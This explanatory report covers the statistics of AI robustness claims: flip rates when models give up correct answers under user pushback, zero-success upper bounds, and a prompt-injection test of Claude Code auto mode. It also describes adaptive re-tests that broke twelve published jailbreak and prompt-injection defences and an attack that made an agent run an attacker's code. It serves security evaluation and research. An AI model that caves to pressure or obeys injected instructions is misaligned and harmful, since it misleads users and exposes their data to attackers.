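# False confidence from published AI robustness results, and how to limit the claims

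## What a robustness result measures and where false confidence can enter

An AI model's robustness is the degree to which its behaviour stays correct when its input changes in a stated way. A model may do well on clean questions but badly when the same questions contain spelling mistakes or come from a user who argues with it or wants it to misbehave. Much current robustness research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

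Some researchers worry that robustness results give too much reassurance to the people who build, buy and regulate AI systems. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer of safety benchmarks (standard sets of test inputs with a scoring method) feared that benchmarks could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. False confidence here means belief in a system's reliability that exceeds what the evidence supports, so a buyer who trusts a model based on ten test questions has false confidence even if the model never fails.

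### How a robustness test works

A robustness test starts with a baseline task that the model can attempt under ordinary conditions. The tester then applies a manipulation, which is any change to the input meant to shift the model's answer or action. The tester uses a scoring rule to judge whether the behaviour is still correct, and counts the results over many cases to get a rate.

Take a factual question. Someone asks a model what Brendan Canty does for a living, and the model answers, correctly, that Canty is a musician. The user then says that the answer is poet and asks whether the model is sure. No new information has come in, so the model should stay with musician. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran a two-turn test of this kind over four sets of questions. Its main result is a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers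 that a manipulation turns into wrong ones:

flip rate = (answers correct before and wrong after) ÷ (answers correct before)

If a model gets 400 of 500 questions right and abandons 60 of those answers under pressure, its flip rate is 60/400, or 15%. The calculation excludes the 100 questions it initially got wrong.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses the same flip rate and adds a recovery rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right after pushback. Other instruments count every change of position, so a model that corrects itself looks the same as one that caves in, as Huang and Zhang point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). For example, *FIGS* (2026) applied an existing flip-counting method to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence partway through, and the method recorded a flip in 25 of them.

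The baseline also needs care, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and some answers would change on a second asking even if nobody objected. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation without the user's pushback and subtract the share of answers that change anyway. If 15% of answers change with pushback and 5% change without it, the pushback accounts for 10 percentage points.

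Robustness to deliberate attacks is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a manipulation achieves its aim. One common aim is a jailbreak, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A judge, which may be a person or another program, decides whether each attempt worked. A low rate counts as evidence of robustness, but studies calculate the rate in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that studies often count goals instead of attempts, and that some count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, the number in one study they examined, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The success rate for the same attack on the same model could therefore be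 reported as 1% or 98%. To tell which kind of rate a paper reports, readers need the counting rule and the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants, can change and can spend.

### What was tested and what a sentence covers

The tested task family is the set of tasks, manipulations, models and settings from which researchers drew a study's test cases. In Ma and colleagues' study, it includes questions with known answers, a single scripted objection, and four fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The scope of a claim is the set of situations it covers, which may differ from the tested task family. The claim "These models often gave up correct answers after one objection" stays close to the test, while "Language models cave in to social pressure" also covers medical advice, hour-long arguments and models that did not yet exist.

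Both sentences fit the data equally well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any finite set of observations is consistent with many incompatible generalisations. The rival descriptions predict different results only in untested cases. Another thousand questions written in the same way may not distinguish between them, because every description predicts the same result on those questions.

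Ordinary statistics can justify some conclusions beyond the test itself. In its *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give sufficient conditions for inferring expected performance from a test score: the test data are independent of the model (no training on the answers), the items are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Meeting those conditions does not justify conclusions about a different kind of task or a general trait such as "resistance to manipulation". For such conclusions, Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state the further assumptions, look for evidence for and against them,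 and narrow the conclusion to what that evidence supports.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* that robustness is "not a single context-free property of a model". In their experiments, it depended on the combination of model, task, input form and scoring procedure. A robustness claim that names only the model therefore omits most of what produced the result.

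### Accidents, pressure and attacks

Kumar and Mishra (2025) observe in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that the field has no standard definition of robustness, which makes studies hard to compare. This is partly because the word covers three different situations.

Accidental variation includes typos, clumsy grammar, irrelevant text and database columns returned in a new order. Social pressure comes from a user who insists, flatters, pleads or claims authority, often sincerely. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses an input to make the model fail, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page the model will read.

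The wording of an input may not reveal whether it is a typing error, an attack or social pressure. Kumar and Mishra note that researchers have used typographical errors as attack tools. These inputs come about in different ways, which affects how a measured rate can be interpreted. Typing errors occur with some natural frequency, so a tester can in principle sample them and report a meaningful average. An attacker searches for an input that works, so the average over a static test set, a list of inputs fixed in advance, may have little to do with what the attacker finds. This is especially true of an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the particular defence. Social pressure probably falls somewhere between the two, because most users object in ordinary ways, but a persistent one may learn what changes the model's answer.

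European law draws part of this distinction. In the AI Act, *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. A separate paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, against tool failures, altered data formats and rephrased instructions. It leaves adversarial attacks out of scope, so a good score on its tests is not evidence for or against an agent's resistance to jailbreaks.

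A manipulation also has to leave the task intact, or a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model. Liu and colleagues had human raters compare garbled questions with the originals. The raters judged that 88.3% of the sampled questions kept both their meaning and the information needed to answer them with the lightest typos, and 63.3% with the heaviest. A test can therefore underestimate a model's robustness as well as overestimate it.

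### Robustness is not reliability

Robustness tests measure what a manipulation changes, and may show little about how good the model's answers were beforehand. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia, however hard the user argues, resists pressure consistently but is wrong every time. Reliability is a broader concept. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), following an international standard, defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions.

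In Ma and colleagues' results, the model Qwen3-8B changed only 6.1% of its correct answers under pressure on questions about little-known people and things, a very low flip rate for that study. But it had answered only 24.7% of those questions correctly to begin with. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would answer about 247 correctly and change 15 of those answers under pressure, while the other 753 would be wrong before anyone objected.

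Ratios behave similarly. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by baseline accuracy, with a ceiling of 1. An agent that succeeds at 30% of its tasks in both conditions scores 1.0, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, even though the second agent is more useful. They chose this deliberately, because they want measures of reliability that do not simply repeat accuracy. They treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency between runs, predictability of failure and the severity of the harm failures cause. The ratio becomes misleading when it is reported without the baseline accuracy.

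Making a model less likely to change its answers can also make it less reliable. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure, its flip rate on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when shown good evidence also fell, by about 49 to 54 points depending on how the evidence was presented. On some other question sets the same training improved both rates, so the trade-off was common in their results but not universal. Reporting only the flip rate would have made the training look successful whether or not the model had become worse at correcting its errors.

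### Where false confidence can enter

Suppose a paper reports a 2% flip rate on 500 trivia questions, and a hospital manager who reads it lets staff rely on the model when they check drug doses. The manager's trust may be misplaced because of a problem with the test, the paper's wording or the manager's own reading, and each explanation needs different evidence.

The test may be weaker than it looks. The scripted objection may have been feeble, the tester may have tried it once where a real user would have tried it five times, or the judge may have missed failures. A judge can also mislead in ways that its overall accuracy doesn't reveal. In an illustration by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because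 the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Sample size matters too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that a test that finds no harmful outputs supports only an upper bound on how often they occur. Evidence about weak tests comes from statistics, from comparisons of automated judges with human ones, and above all from repeat tests in which someone attacks the same system harder.

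A paper may claim more than its test shows, even when the experiment is sound. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim (these attacks succeeded this often), an inferential claim (attacks of this kind would succeed about this often) and an evaluative claim (this system is safer). Authors can move from one to the next within a paragraph, or within a single sentence if they make a generic claim, an unquantified present-tense statement such as "language models resist flattery". They can also limit the claim to what they tested. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) describes models that resisted emotional stories but mostly obeyed a crude instruction to reverse their decision, and calls the resistance "content-type-specific". An audit that compares titles, abstracts and conclusions with the methods would expose an overclaim, but rerunning the experiment would not, since the numbers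 would be the same.

Readers may infer more than a paper claims. Our hospital manager could read a careful sentence about trivia and still draw a conclusion about drug doses. Reynolds describes the longer chain behind such a decision, which runs from test answers to the base model, then to a product built on it, to work from that product that a human has reviewed, and finally to consequences. Good evidence for each link is not enough to support the whole chain, because the studies of successive links may cover different systems or populations. To find out what readers infer, researchers have to ask them, ideally in experiments that vary the wording and hold the result fixed. The benchmark developer's worry that readers get a false sense of safety is an informed impression, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

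Writers on AI safety often treat these problems as one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow setting but that people interpret as evidence of broader safety. The term covers both overstatement by authors and misreading by readers, though rewriting the abstract fixes the overstatement and may do little about the misreading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world, which is hard to attribute to a single problem for the same reason. When a model that tested well fails in use, the test may have been weak, the paper may have claimed too much, or the buyer may have used the model for something that nobody had tested or claimed.

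## What can be inferred when a test finds few or no failures

A robustness test is most reassuring when every manipulation fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a result in August 2026. It had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

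The attacks were prompt injections, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read during a task, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. Outside a test, a successful attack in one of these scenarios would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or financial fraud.

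### The Claude Code test

In manual mode, the user has to approve most actions Claude Code takes on files, on the command line or online. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, makes those decisions instead, and separate filters scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode: Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The lab also ran the scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent, where 5.83% of attempts succeeded in a mode with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% in a mode with full access. Those percentages match 42 and 137 successes out of 720, so each model evidently faced 720 attempts.

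Two features of the design make the result more credible. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios, so it could not tune its safeguards to them. The attackers had refined their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so none of the tested models had been used to develop them. But this also means that nobody was looking for weaknesses specific to auto mode. The test covered one version of each product, and both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions.

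Anthropic also reports that with the permission checks switched off and no other safeguards, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 under auto mode. Two successes are too few to show that auto mode helped. If it made no difference, each success would be equally likely to occur with or without it, so both would occur without auto mode one time in four. The test is therefore decent evidence that these models resist these scenarios, but very weak evidence that auto mode adds to their resistance.

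### The upper bound after zero successes

An attack that works occasionally can still fail 720 times in a row. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the probability that all 720 fail is 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 49%. If the chance is 1%, that probability drops to 0.07%, so 720 failures in a row practically rule out a 1% success rate.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result 5% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

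95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Independent trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 720 independent attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the success rate, because any rate from zero to about 0.4% is consistent with the data.

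The calculation also assumes that the scoring is correct. If the judge detects only half of the successful attacks, 720 attempts with no recorded success provide about as much evidence as 360 correctly scored ones, and the bound doubles to roughly 0.8%.

### Ten attempts at the same scenario

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, rather than 720 different attacks. Runs of the same scenario probably share a task and a hidden instruction, and differ mainly because the model chooses its words and actions partly at random. If the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the nine repeats would add no information. The test would then contain 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

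The truth probably lies somewhere between those extremes. Survey statisticians handle this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts within a scenario are no more alike than attempts from different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts per scenario, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is approximately:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten attempts per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 379 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8%. With ρ = 0.4, they are equivalent to about 157, and the bound is 1.9%.

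A test with no successes gives no information about ρ, because every attempt had the same outcome, but a test with a few successes gives some. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Two of the tests used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks over time, with 200 attempts per scenario.

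In the coding test, with the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%). If those successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 13. Successes were much more clustered in the computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical interface. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, whereas successes spread at random would have occurred in about nine.

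In that scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, or 7.5%. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail 46% of the time, so a test with only ten attempts per scenario could easily miss a real weakness.

These Shade results imply a ρ of roughly 0.1 or less. A third test in the system card, which used a web browser, implies a ρ of around 0.4. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked on average. None of these figures come from Claude Code in auto mode, so they're only a rough guide to how its failures would cluster.

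The 4% figure has the advantage of not depending on ρ. For scenarios like the 72 tested, it is an upper bound on the share in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Running each scenario a hundred times instead of ten would find more of the weak spots within the 72, but the test would still cover only 72 scenarios. Pooling the results for the three Claude models has the same limitation, because all three faced the same set.

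### Repeated attacks

A 0.4% risk per attempt can add up to a large risk if an attacker tries many times. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Since 0.4% is an upper bound, the real risk could be much lower. At 0.01% per attempt, the chance would be about 2%. Finding no successes in 720 attempts is not enough to tell these cases apart. To show that 200 attempts carry less than a 5% risk in total, a tester would need about 11,700 independent attempts without a success.

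The formula applies to an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 200 unrelated targets. Prompt injection makes this easy because, as Anthropic points out in the system card, one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

The formula assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying the same target. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never in others, so later attempts add less risk than earlier ones. In the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 38%, but the measured figure was 20%. For Opus 5, the measured chance was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

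VentureBeat reports a more extreme case from the system card of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one breach would exceed 99% within 25 tries. The measured chance was 78.6% after 200 tries, which is still high but grew more slowly than the formula implies.

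Clustering therefore makes a clean test result less informative, because there are fewer independent observations than attempts. But it also makes repeated attempts against a single target less likely to succeed than the simple formula suggests. Readers can't work out either effect from a paper that reports only the rate per attempt.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Every bound so far applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test, not to kinds the testers would never have produced. If an attack of such a kind worked every time, the chance of getting 720 failures in Trajectory Labs' test would be the same as if the attack didn't exist, so the result is no evidence for or against it.

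Even for similar scenarios, the 4% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios tested behave like a random sample from some larger population. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how Trajectory Labs chose them. If the firm wrote scenarios that it found interesting or realistic, it isn't clear what population the bound applies to.

Anthropic's other results show how much the choice of test matters. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface, but none succeeded in a coding test. Auto mode also did less well on other tests in the post that announced the result of zero. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones the classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it still missed 7% of them, down from 12%. In a separate study with 1,053 paid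 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands researchers slipped into coding sessions, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. These two tests measured how well the classifier judged actions it was shown, whereas in Trajectory Labs' test an attack first had to get past the model.

The difference between a typical case and a chosen one can be put in symbols. Let r(x) be the probability that an attack x succeeds, and let D(x) be the probability that the test's method of choosing cases produces x. Then:

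average risk = the sum of D(x) × r(x) over all x

worst-case risk = the largest r(x) among all x that the threat model allows

A random sample of cases gives information about the average risk but may give almost none about the worst-case risk. If 100 of a million possible hidden instructions always work and the rest never do, the average risk is 0.01%, and a test of 720 randomly chosen instructions would find no successes 93% of the time. But the worst-case risk is 100%, and an attacker who discovers one of the 100 can use it repeatedly.

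Average risk is therefore a suitable measure for ordinary typing errors, but it is suitable for deliberate attacks only if attackers choose their attacks roughly as the testers did. Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and adaptive attackers have broken other defences that had done well on such collections.

Anthropic also points out that the worst-case risk measured by its adaptive tests can overstate the danger to an ordinary user whom nobody has singled out. The tests let the attacker practise on the same scenarios used for scoring, with many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Worst-case risk is more relevant to a company with valuable secrets, because a competent attacker may consider those secrets worth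 several weeks of work.

### How Anthropic and others described the result

Anthropic worded its main finding narrowly: "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded" against three named models in auto mode, with the product versions in a footnote. Near the end of the post, it added that auto mode reduces risk for most users but does not eliminate it, and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. Its current Claude Code documentation has a similar warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

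In the same post, a caption under the results chart makes a much broader, generic claim, "Auto mode protects against prompt injections", and goes on to mention both tool use and browser use. A reader who skims the charts will see this caption and may never reach the footnote.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes two Anthropic staff members who went further. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, had interviewed both at a conference the month before. Cat Wu said there that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main categories of risk. After the post came out, Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that can read private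 data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Shihipar may have been half joking, but taken literally, the remark generalizes from 72 scenarios to the defeat of a whole class of danger.

Willison was impressed but unconvinced. Willison readily accepted that auto mode is better than making people approve every few steps, since they soon click through without reading. But the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and Willison wanted "more independent confirmation" of the prompt-injection result. Trajectory Labs is independent in that it kept its scenarios from Anthropic, but Anthropic commissioned the work and published the findings. Willison also doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of setting up a project. On this view, it is safer to run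 agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

That last recommendation applies even if the attack success rate is low. If an agent has no access to private files, a successful injection can't leak them, whether injections succeed 4% of the time or 0.4%. Schneier (2026), discussing the Gray Swan figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes the compatible view that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One commenter replied that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove the impossibility, and that a different model architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Whether or not general prevention is possible, results like Trajectory Labs' are evidence about specific cases.

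Another result of zero from the same summer is easy to confuse with this one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on the browser test in the system card, which Anthropic ran itself in a different product, Claude Cowork, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% if only the scenarios are independent and about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts are.

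The browser test is much better evidence that auto mode helps than that either model is safer than the other. With extended reasoning on, auto mode cut the attack success rate against the older model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The test is poor evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode, because their results differ by only that one success. In the computer-use test, Anthropic treats a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts as indistinguishable from noise, and the same caution applies here.

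The Decoder hedged its headline with "may have" and explained that the zero holds only with auto mode on. It also reported that without those safeguards Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, at 3.7% against 0.93%. That comparison casts some doubt on a remark by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which Willison (2026) had quoted on 25 July, that Opus 5 is "our least prompt injectable model yet". Opus 5 had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Sonnet 5 had lower rates in the coding test and the unprotected browser test. In the system card, Anthropic describes Opus 5 more cautiously as its most robust model in the Opus class.

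The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three variants of an attack on Claude Code in auto mode, five times each, and got it to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase of the reply, auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

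Rehberger's result and Trajectory Labs' are compatible. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, so it arguably fell outside the family of attacks that Trajectory Labs had tested. Fifteen runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely but enough to show that an attack exists, whereas no number of failed attempts could have shown that none did. Anyone who concluded from the August post that auto mode would stop attacks in general was wrong, and the 720 attempts had not supported that conclusion.

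### When a test finds no significant effect

Studies of milder manipulations, such as emotional wording, usually find some failures. Their most reassuring result is usually a difference between two conditions that isn't statistically significant. Researchers and readers often take this to mean that the manipulation has no effect, but that doesn't follow.

In a hypothetical study, researchers ask a model 200 questions, first in neutral wording and then with an emotional story attached. The model gets 150 right the first time and 148 the second.

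| | Right with the story | Wrong with the story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in neutral wording | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Wrong in neutral wording | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 75% to 74%, a net change of −1 percentage point. To work out the uncertainty, only the answers that changed matter. With 12 answers lost and 10 gained, the standard error of the net change is:

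√(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)²/200) ÷ 200 = 2.34 percentage points

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −5.6 to +3.6 points. It includes zero, and a significance test gives a p-value far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers can correctly report no significant effect on accuracy, but their data are also compatible with a five-point loss, which might matter a great deal in practice.

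With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide and the result even further from significance. If "no significant effect" counted as evidence of robustness, testing a model on fewer questions would make it easier to show that the model is robust.

The net change also hides most of the individual changes. With the story, 22 of the 200 answers (11%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as can happen with real models. Of the 150 answers that were right without the story, 12 became wrong, a flip rate of 8%. Someone who asks one of those 12 questions with the story gets a wrong answer, and improvements on other questions don't help them. As with pushback, some of the 22 answers might have changed on a second asking even without the story.

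Equivalence testing is a method for showing that an effect is small. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then test the hypothesis that the true change is a loss at least as large as the margin, and the hypothesis that it is a gain at least that large. If they reject both at the 5% level, they may conclude that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

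In the invented study, the 90% interval runs from about −4.9 to +2.9 points. The researchers could only just claim equivalence with a margin of 5 points in each direction, and could not claim it with a margin of 3. The margin has to be chosen before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise someone could pick 5 in order to claim equivalence.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a large study. Suppose the story has no net effect but still changes 11% of answers. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,050 questions. For 1 percentage point, they would need about 9,400. They could need even more if many of the questions were written from one template, which would raise the same problem as ten attempts at one scenario.

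Even a successful equivalence test on accuracy would show only that gains and losses roughly balance. To claim that individual answers are stable, the researchers should set a maximum acceptable flip rate and show that the upper confidence bound on the flip rate is below it. In the invented study, 12 flips out of 150 give a 95% upper bound of about 13%. With no flips, the formula for zero failures would apply, and 150 initially correct answers would be just enough to support a claim that the flip rate is below 2% for questions of that kind.

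## What happened when published robustness claims were attacked again

The upper bound from a clean test doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the system and looks for a way past it. To find out how much that matters, researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences harder. A defence is anything a developer adds to make a model harder to manipulate, such as extra instructions, extra training or a filter. In one October 2025 re-test, the attackers got past all 12 defences they tried, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

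### Static test sets and adaptive attackers

A static test set doesn't change, so its results are easy to compare between models or versions of one model. Testing with an adaptive attacker instead shows whether a determined person could find an input that works. That result depends on what the attacker knows and how long they keep trying, so it means little without a threat model.

*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, has a fairly complete threat model. The attacker wants the agent to carry out a planted task while it works for the user. They have a description of the defence, can see which actions it blocked, and get 200 evaluations per test case, but they can't see inside the model. The same system might well score better against an attacker who had only 20 evaluations or no description of the defence.

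Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. This assumption is called Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Image classifiers

Researchers had already had this problem with image classifiers, where the threat model was unusually well defined. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the typical version, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Attackers usually found such changes by following the gradient, a calculation of how to alter each pixel to make an error more likely. Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the errors, so the standard attack failed and the classifier looked robust.

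*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes the two best-known re-tests. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on obscured gradients, and broke those seven with attacks tailored to each. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise on thirteen more defences with the same outcome. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacks that exposed flawed defences often already existed when the defences were published. In those cases, the original authors could have found the problem themselves.

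### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections to cover a wide range of techniques, and mostly used the benchmarks from the original papers.

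For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. In some attacks, a program followed gradients or trained an attacking model by trial and error. In others, a language model repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts, or people did the attacking. All of these methods repeat the same steps of proposing an input, scoring the result and revising the best candidates.

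| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions that remind the model of its real task or tell it to refuse harm | 95% or more for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO |
| Training | Further training on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate detector that screens text | 90% or more for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
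| Secret knowledge | A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% for MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents. The adaptive search succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of the AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used.

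The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, a query being one attempt on the defended system. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. The human attackers, more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The human result is higher partly because it pools everyone's attempts. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

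When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on it, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding PromptGuard changed neither figure. A developer who tested PromptGuard on GPT-5 Mini with only the standard attack would have seen a perfect score, but the model would have scored the same without PromptGuard.

Some defences had an effect. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard cut it from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too. The re-test refutes the claim that these defences stop attackers, but it doesn't show that all of them are useless.

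Another team later got a similar result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that the existing defences that were strongest on static benchmarks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had low attack success rates there but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so the 50% figure does not estimate the rate for cases in general.

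### The same scenarios with one round and with fifteen

Nasr and colleagues' before-and-after comparison often changes more than the attack, because the original papers used different models and settings. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using 21 scenarios in which a model does office work, such as reviewing expense claims, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not.

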